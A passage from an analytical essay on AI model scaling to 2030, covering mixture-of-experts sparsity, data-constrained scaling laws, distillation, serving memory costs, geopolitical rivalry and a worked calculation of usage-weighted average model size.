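The leading open models are already close to that 96%, although the limit is for a cluster of 32 chips and may not apply to a much larger one. DeepSeek-V3 has a sparsity of 94.5% by the same formula, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are both at 96.9%. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) gives figures that put Kimi K3 at 96.3%, slightly less sparse than K2. If developers have reached the sparsity that their hardware handles well, further growth in total parameters will bring similar growth in active parameters, as it did from K2 to K3. That would make Capgemini's proportional assumption more accurate for the years to 2030 than it was for 2024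 to early 2026, but a single pair of models is weak evidence for such a change.

### Larger models for scarce text

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model never sees the same text twice. A developer with more compute than fresh text can either train on the text repeatedly or train a larger model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, compared the two at Cornell University. In one experiment, they had 500 million tokens of text and enough compute for any one of these three models:

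| Parameters | Passes through the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The largest model had the lowest perplexity and also did best on average across 19 language tasks. When training text is repeated, a model starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text, and Lovelace and colleagues found that each further pass does more damage than the one before. A larger model memorises faster, but it makes fewer passes over the text for the same compute.

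Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far this can go if compute is unlimited. With 200 million tokens of text and standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero, to about 30 times its usual strength. With that change, loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the Chinchilla size for that much text.

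The returns shrink quickly, however. On the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, growing a model from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.135, and growing it from there to infinity would lower the loss by only another 0.035. Averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than the curve predicts for a single model of any size.

The most extreme projection comes from the research company Q Labs. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extends a similar law to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations. The recommended size is about 7,000 times the Chinchilla size, or roughly 1.75 quadrillion parameters, spread over a group of models that make predictions together. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters would take up about 875 terabytes, more than 600 times as much as Kimi K3. Nobody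 could serve such a system at an ordinary price, so its main use would be to train smaller models.

Kimi K2 trained on about 30,000 times as much text as Lovelace and colleagues used in these experiments, and nobody has shown that the same trade-off holds at that scale. Developers can also generate text or spend the compute on reinforcement learning instead of building larger models. Recent open models were trained on many tokens per parameter, which suggests that a shortage of text isn't yet forcing their developers to build larger ones. The argument will matter more as frontier training runs come closer to using all the available human-written text.

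### Reinforcement learning and distillation

A model that almost never succeeds at a task learns little from reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 comparison, shows this with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. When the only reward was for finishing the task, the smallest model made little progress at first, while the largest improved quickly. The largest also ended with the highest success rate under all four reward schemes, and its lead grew during training.

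The benefit of size seems to level off. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more mathematical reasoning from the same compute and number of examples, but that each increase in size helped less than the last. A gain between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would gain between 1 and 3 trillion. Each practice attempt also takes more compute with a larger model.

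Even so, a provider can train a large model and then use distillation to pass part of what it has learned to a smaller one. Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight models into one with 300 million parameters, an eighth of the group's combined size. The distilled model kept 83% of the group's improvement over the best single model of that size they had trained directly.

Facts are harder to distill into a small model than reasoning is. If Li is right that facts don't compress, a student model with a tenth of its teacher's parameters will score about 16 points lower than the teacher on his test, however good the teacher's outputs are. A provider that wants a small model to reason well has good reason to build a large teacher, but customers who need obscure facts without a search tool will still want to use the teacher itself.

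### More memory, and more demand for it

New servers make large models less expensive to run. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold.

The largest models gain most from the new hardware. Nvidia reports that its GB300 NVL72 rack processes up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as an older server with eight H200 chips when running DeepSeek V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as many when running Kimi K3. Memory probably explains much of the difference. At 4 bits per parameter, V4-Pro needs about 0.8 terabytes, which fits in the older server's 1.1 or so, but K3 needs about 1.4. Nvidia's throughput figures are a vendor's best case, and the 80-fold gain may mostly reflect how slowly the older server runs a model that doesn't fit in its memory.

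Capacity used to run larger models can't also serve more requests. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so it needs more than three times as much compute per token if compute rises in proportion to active parameters. A provider that moved all its customers from K2 to K3 while its capacity grew 4.6-fold could then serve only about 1.4 times as many tokens as before, and few providers expect demand to grow that slowly.

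The parameters also share memory with the data that a model keeps about each conversation. Agents produce very long conversations, and SemiAnalysis notes that these strain the chips' fast memory so much that providers have to move some of the data to slower memory. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips. The supply of high-end memory already limits how many AI servers manufacturers can build, so a larger model now leaves less memory for longer conversations and more users.

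Reusing stored conversation data keeps K3's price down. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens for new text and $0.30 for text the model has recently processed. In coding work, over 90% of the input is recently processed text, so input averages about $0.57 or less per million tokens. This makes K3 affordable for agents that reread the same files many times, but the provider must store that data.

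### Rivalry between companies and countries

Some developers treat size as an achievement in itself. Moonshot describes K3 as part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and points out that its models were the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. It admits in the same announcement that K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These statements are advertising, but they show what Moonshot thinks will impress customers and investors.

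Governments also take an interest in large models. The Beijing city government's English website carried Beijing Fabu's article about K3, headlined *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. In South Korea, the science ministry supports a national programme for "sovereign" foundation models, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim et al., 2026) acknowledges funding from the programme. Such funding lets a developer build a model that customers alone might not pay for, although the model doesn't have to be very large.

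Access to American models has become less certain, which gives other countries a further reason to build their own. In June 2026, Chang reported that Anthropic had suspended global access to Mythos and Fable after the US government imposed export controls. At the time, Chinese developers were moving quickly to models with more than a trillion parameters to narrow the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. They were still competing hard on price, which limits how large a model they can afford to serve.

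The evidence about rivalry among the American companies is weaker. According to a leak reported by Wallstreetcn, OpenAI moved computing power back to pre-training in late 2025 because it saw that Anthropic was ahead there, but the leaker got the month of GPT-6's release wrong. Spending is better documented. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Neither company has to spend that money on larger models, but a company that fears falling behind can afford to build them while also trying other approaches.

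### Are small models enough for agents?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at Nvidia, argues against the habit of sending every request to one large general model. An agent breaks a job into many calls to a language model, most of them fairly simple, such as filling in a form for another program. A small model can handle these at much lower cost. The paper also outlines how a company could move its existing agents to small models.

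The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) proposes the same division of work, with small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgements or very long texts. It argues that difficulty coordinating tools and data, rather than gaps in the model's knowledge, often holds an agent back.

The main reply is that small differences in reliability add up over a long job. If a job has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes only 22% of the time. This could be why models with similar scores on science questions differ so much on long programming jobs. The reinforcement learning results also suggest that size helps, since the larger models became better agents, but the largest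 had only 7 billion parameters, so the results show only that very small models are worse than small ones.

The reply is strongest against using a small model for every step. Suppose the small model is as reliable as the large one on 40 easy steps out of the 50. If the large model does only the other 10, the job still succeeds 61% of the time. If the large model costs ten times as much per step, this mixed system costs 72% less than using the large model throughout. But the software that assigns the steps has to recognise the hard ones in advance, and each hard step it wrongly gives to the small model lowers the job's chance of success.

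The Nvidia researchers are therefore probably right about most model calls, but wrong if they mean that large models will become unimportant. The calculation leaves out real agents' ability to check their work and recover from mistakes, which helps the weaker model more.

### One large model and many small ones

Providers can sell both large and small models, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do within their model families. The evidence that providers of closed models do the same is indirect. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. In Li's tests of factual knowledge, GPT-5 scored 76%, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored 68% to 72%, and GPT-5.5 scored 83%. OpenAI may have served smaller models for a while before releasing a much larger one, though the lower scores could also reflect a greater tendency to refuse questions.

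When a provider sells both, its largest model can grow enormously without much effect on the average model in use. Suppose that a provider has a large model with 1 trillion parameters and a small one with 100 billion, and that the large one processes 10% of all tokens. Weighted by use, the average size is

10% × 1,000 billion + 90% × 100 billion = 190 billion

The provider now replaces the large model with one of 10 trillion parameters and charges ten times as much per token. If customers keep spending the same amount on it, they can buy only a tenth as many tokens. Its share falls to 1%, and the other requests go to the small model:

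1% × 10,000 billion + 99% × 100 billion = 199 billion

The largest model has grown tenfold and the average by 5%. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Large model | Share of tokens | Small model | Average weighted by use | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 10% | 100 billion | 190 billion | – |
| 10 trillion | 1% | 100 billion | 199 billion | ×1.05 |
| 10 trillion | 1% | 300 billion | 397 billion | ×2.1 |
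| 10 trillion | 5% | 100 billion | 595 billion | ×3.1 |
| 10 trillion | 10% | 100 billion | 1,090 billion | ×5.7 |

The average stays almost flat only if customers respond strongly to the higher price. If the new model kept just 5% of tokens, the average would triple, as Capgemini assumes. That could happen if agents running on the best model did enough valuable work to justify the cost. Growth in the small model also matters because nearly every request goes to it. If the small model tripled in size and the large model kept 1% of tokens, the average would double.

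The example counts only the tokens that customers pay for. A large teacher model also uses energy to generate training text for its students. If both models are dense, a 10-trillion-parameter teacher generating 1 trillion tokens needs as much computation as the 100-billion-parameter model serving 100 trillion. Capgemini's estimate leaves out the energy used to train language models, so a scenario built the same way would miss this work even if it accurately predicted the average model in use.
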